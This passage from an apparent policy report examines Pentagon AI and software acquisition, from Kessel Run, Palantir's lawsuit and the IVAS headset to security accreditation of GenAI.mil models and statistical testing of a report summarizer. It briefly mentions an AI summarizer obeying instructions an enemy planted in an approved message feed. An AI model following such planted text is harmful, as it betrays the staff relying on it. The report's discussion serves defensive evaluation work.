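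There is even less evidence from testing. The software pathway required the Air Force to have an approved test strategy before the program entered its main development phase in 2021, but it still had none for Block 20 by the end of fiscal year 2024. The Air Force planned to start operational tests only when the new software could run the whole mission. In the meantime, it released updates and refined them based on users' comments. Test officials watched two usability trials and a major exercise, but none was designed to show whether the software was effective.

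Security testing had a similar gap. Testers assessed one center's cyber defenses in October 2023 and February 2024, but operational constraints and system administrators' decisions kept them from examining the Block 20 software and equipment on site. DOT&E said it lacked the data to judge Block 20's effectiveness, suitability or security.

In March 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force software factories* reported that Kessel Run was also changing how it did business, over some people's objections. At a later handover of command, a general praised the departing leader for guiding the unit through "a period of intense change", according to Blumenstein's *Delivering combat advantage*.

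The record is mixed evidence in the argument over barriers. New management got useful tools to troops far sooner than 10.2 had, but the hardest part, replacing dozens of connected applications, was still slow. Users could also check the refueling planner's output, since they would probably notice a tanker in the wrong place.

The Air Force's handling of the old system suggests that testing need not block fielding. Between November 2016 and May 2017, testers found security weaknesses in two upgrades to 10.1, and earlier testing had revealed a serious incompatibility with another command system. Commanders fielded both upgrades anyway because, according to DOT&E, they thought the new capabilities were worth the risk. Advocates of speed want commanders to accept risk in much the same way, but these commanders had test results when they decided.

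### The Army's intelligence system and Palantir's lawsuit

Army analysts use the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A), a network of software and servers, to collect and combine intelligence from many sources. The division wants its summarizer to do a much smaller version of this job. Contractors assembled DCGS-A from many separate tools, and in 2012 Army testers judged a new release unsuitable for troops and vulnerable to cyberattack. Some units in Afghanistan asked for Palantir's commercial software instead.

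In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a contract worth about $206 million, under which one company would develop and integrate the next version. Palantir had a finished product to sell, so it had little to offer under those terms.

GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, rejected Palantir's complaint in May 2016. Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. In October 2016 Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs, either as sold or with modifications. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had done so. An appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2018.

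Neither court decided that Palantir's software was better, so the Army had to find out for itself. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work worth up to $876 million over ten years, and it sensibly had soldiers try both companies' products. The Army picked Palantir in March 2019, more than three years after first asking for bids.

The case strongly supports the claim that existing law allows good purchases. The preference for commercial products was more than 20 years old when the Army ignored it, and the eventual trial by soldiers took place under a standard contract. The evidence that the Army lacked skill is weaker. Its officials had surveyed the market and knew about Palantir, but they had already decided on development. A lawsuit changed their minds, but more training might not have had the same effect.

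The remedy also depended on a company with the money to sue its largest potential customer. A small AI firm in the same position might have given up after GAO's ruling.

### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was the Army's attempt to adapt Microsoft's commercial augmented-reality headset for close combat. The headset would show soldiers maps, sensor images and targeting information. Development began in 2018, and in 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion.

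The headset then had hardware and software faults. Soldiers testing version 1.0 gave poor feedback, and the Army never tested version 1.1 in operational conditions, according to GAO's July 2026 assessment. The Army still bought almost 10,000 units of the two versions. An Army evaluation found them hard to wear and no better than the equipment soldiers already had, so the headsets are in storage.

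Version 1.2 was meant to fix the problems, but it did not adequately address the weight on soldiers' helmets or the poor performance in low light. The Army decided not to produce it and will use 400 units to help design a successor. In April 2025 the Army approved transferring the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a defense technology company. Five months later Anduril announced it would develop a prototype for the successor program, according to Task & Purpose. The company had designed its own headset with the battery in the soldier's chest plate, to take weight off the neck.

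GAO estimates the cost of IVAS at $1.8 billion. The effort to field versions 1.0 and 1.1 accounts for about $1.3 billion of that, or roughly $130,000 for each headset now in storage. Software made up less than 1 percent of that effort's cost. The program reported that its software met 100 percent of current requirements, even though soldiers preferred their old equipment.

This case counts against the idea that user feedback will correct a rushed product. The program collected feedback, and GAO gives it full credit for doing so. But the Army kept buying headsets while the complaints came in, and the next version did not fix the problems soldiers had reported.

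The OTA's share of the blame is less certain. It let the Army skip a second competition, which would have been one chance to ask whether the headset was ready. But GAO mainly criticizes the Army's decision to produce the headset with so little evidence from realistic tests, and an official could make the same mistake under a standard contract. The flexible agreement may even have limited the loss. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling, and GAO reports that the Army had cut back both the program and the value of the award.

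GAO calls the usual pattern "failing slow". Officials commit large sums early, partly because they fear losing their budget, and the program then drags on for years. Leading companies reconsider each product at least every six months and hold back most of their money until they have a basic version that works. If the Army had worked this way, it would probably have stopped at a few hundred headsets.

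### What carries over to a rented model

Huge development bills are the part of this history least likely to recur. AI companies pay to develop their own models and recover the money from many customers, so the Army would not have to fund development of the model behind its summarizer the way the Air Force funded 10.2. It could also stop paying for a disappointing model without being left with unused equipment.

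However, renting a model takes away a fallback that these programs had. When 10.2 failed, the air operations centers kept running 10.1, and soldiers could go back to their old night-vision equipment. If a supplier withdrew its model, the division would need a second model ready, or staff who could still write the morning summary by hand.

The summarizer would face almost the same trouble with connecting systems. It would draw on report feeds that belong to other offices, which may change them without asking the division. The program office would not control the model either. Connecting the summarizer should be far easier than joining 48 applications, but the Air Force underestimated its task at the start.

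The Palantir ruling applies directly, because frontier models are commercial products. The Army is unlikely to build its own frontier model, but it might well hire a contractor to build software around one, such as a summarizer. The law would require it to check first whether a company already sells a suitable product.

Maven's 90-day sprints worked because officials could tell the developers what to do next. The Army could manage work on the software around a model this way, but not work on the model itself. Maven's small trials should work even better with rented models. If several models were already cleared for Secret data, testers could give each the same few hundred reports in an afternoon and compare the results before anyone signed a large contract.

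Firm contract terms are also still useful if they cover results. A right to stop paying when a new version misses too many reports would give officials the leverage over the supplier that Maven's early managers lacked.

Kessel Run's approach to testing would be riskier with a frontier model. The Air Force could expect Block 20 to mature eventually, even if the date kept slipping. A model that the supplier replaces every four months never matures, so a rule of testing only mature software would postpone the test indefinitely.

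The headset is the least reassuring of these programs, because the Army bought almost 10,000 of them even though their faults were obvious to anyone who wore one. If an AI model left a report out of a fluent summary, the omission would be much harder to notice.

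## Can security accreditation keep pace with new models?

The Army cannot switch on its summarizer until an official accepts the security risk in writing, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. So far the Pentagon has fallen well short of that target on GenAI.mil, its main AI portal. The newest Gemini model arrived there about eight weeks after its commercial release, even though the Pentagon had already approved Google's service. ChatGPT, which was new to the portal, took 203 days from announcement to launch. Pentagon offices have begun several reforms to shorten these waits, but no office appears to have published a figure for the time saved.

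### What the official decides

Accreditation rests on a 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, and on the Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Carahsoft's *Memorandum Accelerating Secure Software* (2025), a briefing from a software reseller. Because the requirement comes from a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive much of the paperwork but not the authorization itself. For the division's summarizer, the process would run roughly like this:

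1. The program office rates the harm that would follow if someone stole the summarizer's data, altered it or cut off access to it.
2. The office picks security measures, called controls, from a NIST catalog of more than 1,000. Examples are requiring an ID card to log in, encrypting stored reports and recording who opened each one.
3. Engineers put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
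4. Assessors from outside the team check the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff, scanning the software and sometimes trying to break in.
5. The program office lists the weaknesses it has not fixed, with a date for fixing each one.
6. The authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessors' report and the list of weaknesses, and can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.
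7. The office keeps monitoring the system, and a significant change can send it back for another assessment.

The assessors' report will almost always list some weaknesses in the summarizer, and the official judges whether the mission is worth the risk of running it with them. The official would have to answer for a break-in and would probably get little credit for saving a week, so they will naturally tend to be cautious.

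An approval usually lasts up to three years. A supplier that replaces its model every four months would go through about nine versions in that time, so how officials handle each change matters as much as the initial approval. If a new model runs on the same servers, behind the same login and with the same data, the official could reasonably call it a minor change, even though it might be the biggest change of the year for the officer who reads the morning summary.

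### Cloud, model and application

Impact Levels apply to cloud services. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records, and Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of it, along with unclassified systems that matter to national security. Higher levels bring stricter rules on who may share or run the hardware and which networks it may connect to. GenAI.mil operates at Level 5. Clearance for Secret data at Level 6, which the division needs, is "a much higher hurdle", according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026).

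Level 6 approval for a cloud does not by itself mean the Army may use the summarizer, because the model and the application raise separate security questions.

| What needs approval | Main security questions | For the summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Can outsiders or other customers reach the data? Who runs the servers? | DISA clears the hosting service at Level 6. |
| Model | Does the supplier keep what users type, or train on it? Can anyone tamper with the model? Can the model reach systems it should not? | Reviewers examine the version that will run in that cloud. |
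| Application | Who can log in? What data does the tool read, and where does its output go? | The Army's authorizing official examines the report feeds, access controls and screen. |

These distinctions affected OpenAI. By mid-2025 the Pentagon had cleared Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's technology for the highest classification level, yet ChatGPT did not reach the unclassified portal until the end of August 2026. ChatGPT is a separate product that stores users' files, projects and conversations, so reviewers have more to examine than with the model alone in Microsoft's cloud.

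It is also getting harder to tell one application from another. By April 2026 staff had built more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil, with authorization to operate at Level 5, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Nobody could have assessed that many separately in a few weeks, so the agents presumably inherited the portal's approval. That is reasonable for an agent that reformats a spreadsheet its maker could already open, but more worrying for one that moves data between offices, because the portal's assessors would never have seen that connection.

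### Reusing and automating approvals

Even under reciprocity, an Army official who relied on the Air Force's assessment would decide for the Army, because a break-in would damage the Army's network. An official who cannot see the full assessment, or who doubts the other office's methods, has a fair reason to repeat the work. Reciprocity saves time only where offices share their evidence and test to a common standard.

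Under continuous authorization, the official approves a team's way of building, checking and monitoring software instead of signing for each release, and the team can then release updates that pass automated checks. Rob Vietmeyer, the Pentagon's chief software officer, wants live dashboards to answer the question "Am I ready to push deploy on it or not?", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. Continuous authorization would work well for the software the Army builds around a model but less well for the model itself, because the supplier trains it out of the Army's sight and scanners that look for known flaws in code can find little in billions of numerical weights.

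The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to speed up accreditation is Software Fast Track, which Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, set up in April 2025. The law firm PilieroMazza's *SWIFT to Launch May 1* explains that Fast Track, unlike the software acquisition pathway, concerns only security approval. Arrington gave her staff 90 days to define security requirements, ways to verify them, secure methods for sharing the results and a faster way for the government to decide on risk. DevX's *DoD launches SWFT program to modernize software acquisition* reports that she said of the existing Risk Management Framework, "I'm blowing up the RMF," and that she hoped not to hear about authorizations at all by the following year.

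MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July* reports that the Pentagon planned to draft the new framework by the end of July 2025, after receiving more than 500 responses from industry. The Pentagon's December summary of those responses supported common requirements, outside assessors and the use of AI for repetitive checks. Anchore's *DoD SWFT Initiative and Promise of cATO Fulfilled*, a blog post from a company that sells software-security tools, describes the goal as central reciprocity, in which the Pentagon validates a product once and any of its offices can then use it.

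Outside assessors could become a new bottleneck. They need to be independent of the company, technically able and cleared to see classified systems, and GovCIO Media & Research reported that such people were hard to find. Companies also warned that their software ingredient lists, which name every component in a product, contain too much data to use without automation. The Army can use these lists to find a vulnerable login library, but it will learn little from them about how a model behaves.

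In September 2025 the Department of War announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and replaces occasional assessments with automated monitoring throughout a system's life. The Pentagon blamed the old framework's static checklists and manual work for slowing delivery. *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (Price, 2025) argued that the key to making the new version work was already in NIST's original guidance, which managed risk across the organization and the mission as well as the individual system. If that is right, the Pentagon's problem was how its offices applied the old framework, and renaming it will not change how they work.

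The newest effort is the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that companies can put their code through the Army's security checks before they have a contract, or even before the Army asks for bids. The tests run in isolated enclosures that keep the code away from operational data. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to log in, submit its code and get a green check mark "within minutes". Companies currently need a military ID card to log in, but the Army plans to open the service to the public. It also plans to use frontier models to strengthen the security tools and help decide which faults to fix first.

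A small company could use Gatekeeper to prepare the summarizer's login screen and report connections while the Army was still choosing a supplier. Gatekeeper would help much less with the model, because the supplier would host it and would not normally hand it over as code.

Arrington and Chiulli described only goals, and Gatekeeper is too new to have results. The only general indication of progress is discouraging. In October 2026, 18 months after Arrington started Software Fast Track, Mitchell wrote that authorizations often still took months. The new construct includes continuous authorization in its principles, so the Pentagon has kept the approval that Arrington hoped to stop hearing about.

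### How ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini. |
| Late December 2025 | The Pentagon announces that xAI's Grok will be added. |
| February 9, 2026 | The Pentagon and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT will join. |
| Late April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, on commercial release since February, reaches the portal. |
| June 16, 2026 | News outlets report that OpenAI expects ChatGPT to go live in early July. |
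| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok go live at Level 5. |

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a custom version of ChatGPT running in an approved government cloud, with military data kept separate and not used for training. OpenAI had accepted an expanded agreement with the Pentagon three days earlier, so nearly all of the 203 days probably came after the signing.

The announcement also misled some readers about which tools staff could use. In February, Breaking Defense described Grok as already on the site, but Nextgov/FCW found that officials had announced no formal deployment by late August, a wait of more than eight months. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over limits on its use ended that plan.

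Engineers spent part of the time building ChatGPT an environment separate from the commercial product, because staff cannot put controlled information into a public service, according to a Pentagon official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former official called the preparation "arduous". Staff had to find computing power, keep track of users and what each may see, gather the data the model would draw on, and anticipate what people would ask. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

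Google had done much of this work before the GenAI.mil portal opened. Its commercial cloud already held Level 5 approval and the government's highest civilian cloud rating for unclassified data, according to Google Cloud (2025). The portal's timeline leaves out the time Google spent earning those approvals, which makes Google's entry look easier than it was.

Comparing ChatGPT's 203 days directly with Hegseth's 30 is slightly unfair, because his 30 days start when a supplier releases a model to the public, whereas the 203 days measure how long a company took to get its product onto a portal. But a company that is not yet on the portal cannot deliver any model there in 30 days. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that ChatGPT also launched with an older model, GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI's latest was GPT-5.6 Terra, and that a person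 familiar with the work said the newer model would come soon.

### Updating a service that already has approval

An update from a supplier already on the portal is a better test of the 30-day target, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said GenAI.mil users got it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. That is nearly twice the target but little more than a quarter of ChatGPT's wait. Some users may have had the model sooner, since Nextgov/FCW reported that it spent several weeks in preview first.

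Dahut said Google can get its products accredited faster than competitors because it separates government data by software within its commercial cloud instead of using separate data centers. She was selling the service, but her explanation is plausible because reviewers have fewer differences to check if the public and military versions run on nearly the same system.

A faster, lighter Gemini model arrived at the same time, though reports disagree about which one. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) lists 3.0 Flash, which Google had released to the public in December. If that is correct, the model reached the portal about four months after its public release. *Pentagon Adds Google's Gemini 3.1 Models To GenAI.Mil Platform* (Jain, 2026) lists 3.1 Flash.

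When a new model comes out every four months, an eight-week lag leaves staff with the latest version for a little over half of each cycle. Meeting the Pentagon's 30-day target would raise that to three-quarters. That would help, but less than getting a supplier onto the portal in the first place.

A supplier needs approval only once at each classification level. In July, the Pentagon's AI chief said he planned to extend GenAI.mil to higher levels (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Every company on the portal would then need approval again for the Secret version, and the division would have to wait for it regardless of what happened on the unclassified site.

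### Needless process or necessary work

Advocates of removing barriers can reasonably ask why ChatGPT took so long to launch. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that OpenAI's technology was already running in an approved government cloud, and that by mid-June the company thought it was only weeks from launch. ChatGPT launched about eight weeks later than expected. It went live on the same day as Grok, although the Pentagon had announced Grok seven weeks before ChatGPT. That would be an unlikely coincidence if each launch had depended only on its own test results. The shared date seems more likely to reflect work on the portal that both needed, or a decision to announce them together.

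Supporters of careful checks can reply that building a separate environment and attacking it to find flaws is the actual security work, and that waiving paperwork would not have sped it up. The portal also had about 1.7 million users by July, so one flaw could have exposed sensitive information from across the department.

The delay may also have come from shortages. If OpenAI's evidence went unreviewed for a month because the only qualified assessors were busy with another system, that wait was unnecessary, even though the review itself was needed. Hiring assessors or buying computing power would shorten such a wait, while waiving rules would remove the check without fixing the shortage.

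My tentative reading is that the spring months probably went mostly to necessary building and testing. The last two months look more like waiting, although a serious flaw found in June would explain them just as well. The Pentagon could settle the question with a dated log for each product, showing when OpenAI submitted its evidence, when reviewers started and finished, what serious flaws they found, and how long the finished product waited for a signature. Long gaps with no activity would point to needless process or too few staff, while serious flaws that OpenAI fixed before launch would justify the wait. Hegseth already requires monthly reports on how quickly his priority projects deploy, including GenAI.mil, so officials may have much of this information.

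Later launches will provide evidence too. If GPT-5.6 Terra reached the portal within a few weeks of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's long wait was largely the time needed to build the environment, which only has to be done once. The case for blaming the process will be much stronger if the next new supplier also takes 200 days, because DISA and the NSA will be well practiced by then.

### A secure system can still be wrong

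When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War announced that its tools were certified for Level 5, "making them secure for operational use". "Secure" here refers to protecting data, not to whether the tools' answers are right.

Gemini's April update illustrates that security approval does not indicate how accurate a model is. Jain reported that the Pentagon's research office said the new models "significantly reduce hallucinations", or made-up answers. The older models had therefore been making up noticeably more, under the same Level 5 approval. This also counts against slow accreditation, because more than 1.3 million people were using the portal and many of them spent the eight weeks with a less accurate model.

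On a Secret network, encryption and logins would not stop an AI summarizer from leaving out a report. They also would not stop it from following instructions that an enemy had planted in a message, because the message would arrive through a feed the Army had approved.

The Pentagon's September instruction on software makes checking performance a separate duty. Harper reported that each part of the department must work out the risks of every AI use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are good enough, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The instruction also requires development teams to record which models and versions they use to write or test code. A similar record of the model inside each fielded tool would help the division too. If the summarizer began missing more reports in March, staff could check whether the supplier had changed the model in February.

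## Can testing keep pace with new models?

Testers can keep pace with new models on a few important tasks if they prepare test material in advance and reuse it for every release. They cannot test every use of every model. A thorough first test of the division's summarizer would take experts about 500 hours, and testing each later release might take about 90. That is manageable for one tool, but the Pentagon has cut the offices that would set the standard for such tests, and suppliers' own documents are a poor substitute.

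### Testing a design that stays still

Military testing grew up around weapons whose design eventually stops changing. A howitzer goes through roughly these steps:

1. The program office sets measurable requirements, such as range, rate of fire and the number of rounds between breakdowns.
2. Engineers run developmental tests on a firing range, and the contractor fixes the faults they find.
3. The program freezes the design and builds guns that match the ones it means to field.
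4. Ordinary crews use those guns in operational tests, under conditions as close to combat as testers can safely arrange.
5. Testers report the results, and officials decide whether to buy in quantity.
6. If the contractor later changes a part, testers repeat the tests that the part could affect.

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 to independently assess how weapons performed. Congress acted after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO.

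Operational testing is slow and expensive, but it is worthwhile when the design is frozen. Crews test the same gun the Army will field, and its job hardly changes from year to year, so the results can stay useful for decades. Even for weapons, GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

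A rented model has neither a fixed design nor a fixed use. If a supplier releases a new model every four months, a three-month test leaves the division one month to use the result before the next model arrives. Testers also can't limit retesting to the parts a change affects. An engineer can explain why a new gunsight won't affect the barrel, but nobody can isolate the effects of retraining a model in that way. An update meant to improve the model's coding might also change how it weighs contradictory reports, so testers have to recheck everything they care about.

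Users also keep giving AI tools new tasks. Pentagon officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Two months later, staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. If an officer asks a summarization tool to rank enemy positions, its clean record on summaries is weak evidence that it will rank them correctly.

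### How many trials it takes

Suppose testers give the summarizer reports whose importance they already know. Each report is one trial, and the summarizer fails a trial if it wrongly leaves the report out.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the highest p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of no failures, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

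To show that the summarizer loses fewer than one report in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials in which it loses none. If an experienced analyst takes ten minutes to grade each trial, grading takes 500 hours for one task and one version of the model.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Hours of expert grading | What the division could still lose, at 300 reports a night |
|---|---|---|---|
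| 1 in 20 | 60 | 10 | 15 reports a night |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 | 3 reports a night |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 2 reports a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 1 report a month |

Each tenfold improvement in the guarantee costs ten times as much work, which is the practical reason for matching the checks to the stakes.

One analyst working full time would need more than 12 weeks, most of the model's life, to grade 3,000 trials. Six analysts could do it in about two weeks, but the people qualified to grade the summaries are the intelligence staff whose time the summarizer is supposed to save.

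Even 500 hours is optimistic, because it assumes that the model makes no mistakes during the test. A model that loses one report in 3,000, which is three times better than required, would still lose at least one in 3,000 trials about 63 percent of the time. With one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim, and with two they need about 6,300. They should also decide beforehand how far they will extend the test, because if they continue until the numbers look good, the result will be less certain than it appears.

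The bigger problem is that failures may not be independent. The model reads several hundred reports together, so a single fault, such as losing track of the end of a long input, could make it drop fifty at once. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of reports in a night and r measures how strongly failures in the same night are correlated, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 300 reports a night and an r of only 0.01, the divisor is about four. The 3,000 reports count as roughly 750 independent trials, and a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above about one in 250.

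If the model always got a night's reports either all right or all wrong, testers would need 3,000 nights of traffic, which is more than eight years. They can shorten this somewhat by shuffling old reports into many artificial nights, but those nights are less realistic because shuffling separates reports that refer to one another.

### Saving expert hours

Testers spend most of the ten minutes reading a report and deciding whether it belongs in the summary. That decision stays the same when the supplier changes the model, so they can record it once in an answer key and reuse the key for every later version. The first test still takes about 500 hours.

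Another AI model can then compare each summary with the key. This automated grading cuts weeks of checking to an afternoon of computing. The grader makes mistakes, but testers can measure them. If it catches only a share s of the real failures, a clean result supports a bound of about 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. A grader that catches 80 percent of failures would weaken the claim from one in 1,000 to one in 800, which is tolerable.

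Testers can estimate that share by writing, say, 200 summaries with a known omission in each and counting how many the grader flags. If it flags all 200, it probably misses fewer than 1.5 percent of errors like those, but the estimate doesn't cover other kinds of error. A summary might mention a report but reverse its meaning, turning "the brigade will not move before dawn" into "the brigade will move before dawn." Unless testers have also tried the grader on errors of that kind, they don't know whether it would catch them. A grader from the same supplier as the summarizer may also miss the kinds of error the summarizer tends to make. The Army would do better to use a model that it holds a copy of, so that the grader doesn't change when the product does.

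Regression tests are the third way to reduce testing work. Testers keep every case that an earlier version got wrong, along with a sample of ordinary cases, and run the whole collection on each new release. This reliably catches large new faults and old ones that return, but it often misses small declines. If a new version lost two reports in 1,000 where the old one lost one, a regression set of 300 cases would show no errors more than half the time. To detect that change with reasonable confidence, testers would need over 20,000 reports for each version.

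With these methods in place, the work for a new release of the summarizer's model might look like this:

| Task | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Replace 300 old reports with recent ones and add them to the answer key | 50 |
| Plant errors in 200 summaries to check the grader | 33 |
| Review 30 false alarms from the grader | 5 |
| Total | 88 |

These figures are illustrative and assume ten minutes per item. Six analysts could finish in about two days, well within Hegseth's 30-day target. Over a year with three releases, the division would need about 260 hours, compared with 1,500 for full expert grading.

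The test reports need refreshing because the enemy changes its habits and new units send reports in new formats. A test set from last winter gradually stops resembling current traffic. Reuse also tempts builders to tune the tool to the test set. If the Army tries ten versions of the model's instructions and keeps the one that scores best on the test set, part of that score is luck. Builders should develop the tool on one set of reports and save another for the final test.

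Leaks of test data are a related risk. According to GAO, guidance the White House budget office issued in April 2025 advises agencies to test AI on data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles real use. The guidance is aimed at ordinary government purchases and probably does not bind a Secret system, but the division should follow it anyway.

None of these methods finds faults that nobody thought to look for, but running the new model in parallel with the old one helps. Each night for ten nights, both models would summarize the same 300 reports. The commander would read only the old model's summary, and analysts would examine where the two disagreed. This would test the new model on 3,000 current reports with very little grading. The comparison will not reveal a report that both models missed, so it works best when the models come from different suppliers. It also requires the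 supplier to keep the old version running for a few weeks after releasing the new one, which the Army has to ask for in the contract.

### Tests that buyers can borrow

The General Services Administration repeatedly tests the performance of competing models for its USAi platform and tracks the results over time. Its staff also test products for reliability before awarding multiyear contracts. Staff told GAO that uses with serious consequences for people need additional testing and monitoring.

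GAO did not publish scores, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tests predict performance in real work. The tests cover chat and administrative support, which are very different from Secret reports about troop movements. The division could still borrow the method and use the scores to narrow eight suppliers to two or three before spending its own analysts' time.

The Pentagon cannot borrow a finished test because no well-defined universal AI tests exist yet. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that AI services are too varied and complex for one. A universal test of accuracy may never exist, since a summarizer and a coding assistant fail in different ways. A common method is much more realistic, and it would address Courtney's complaint that each service sets its own standard of evidence. The Pentagon could decide how many trials a claim needs, how to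 draw the sample and how to report the result. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plans to develop evaluation methods that others can use. The June presidential memorandum ordered standard test methods for national security agencies by October, but no agency has announced them.

The Army has started buying testing as a service through Project Linchpin, which includes a contract for test and evaluation. This may be the most useful arrangement for a division that has no testers of its own, because one team could keep the answer keys for many units' tests and run all the tests whenever a supplier released a model. GAO does not report how many models Linchpin has tested or how long a test takes. The Army would need to make sure that the testing contractor does not sell AI models, or build tools on them, for the same program.

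### Fewer people to set the standard

When Hegseth cut DOT&E in May 2025, he told it to eliminate every function the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorized civilian posts fell by about two-thirds, more than the half that early press reports described, and then partly recovered.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
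| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126, so the size of the cut depends on which posts one counts. The land warfare group, which would normally follow Army programs, has recovered least. Hegseth also closed a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies and would probably have provided guidance on testing AI.

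DOT&E oversaw 173 programs in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024. The number had been between 237 and 266 for several years. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being canceled. The office's program staff told GAO that they now had more programs than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

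Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and improvements in readiness and efficiency. In a speech that November, he argued more generally that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying to reduce risk in operations. His position has some merit. The services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller DOT&E does not stop the Army from testing, and GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

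The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because the office that would document one has lost half its posts. The Pentagon has also offered little evidence to support the cuts. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth in August complaining that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify them. Congress had told DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 spending law on how the reorganization affected testing, but the office had not done so by May.

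These cuts affect the summarizer only indirectly, since DOT&E would not have overseen a tool for one division. But the Pentagon's September instruction on software relies on the office to get testers to accept automated results. The office has to decide when an automated grader is good enough, and it now has about half as many civilian posts as before.

The Responsible AI Division in the CDAO is the other obvious place for this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes its task as speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the division. It had filled three by February 2026, Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according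 to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the GAO report.

The restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's oversight to that of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office "move much more quickly". He may well be right about delivery, but Michael's office also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so the official responsible for clearing obstacles now also oversees the people who are supposed to insist on testing.

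Hegseth's January strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI, which used to center on ethical principles and trustworthiness. GAO reports that the strategy now ties it to model objectivity and to the absence of supplier limits on lawful military use. Neither criterion requires measuring how often a model is wrong.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services under the Pentagon, about one AI use each. Seven respondents said their system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their office had identified no operational risks. GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and the answers date from summer 2025. Still, it is worrying that three respondents did not know, because they were answering about a use their own organization had reported.

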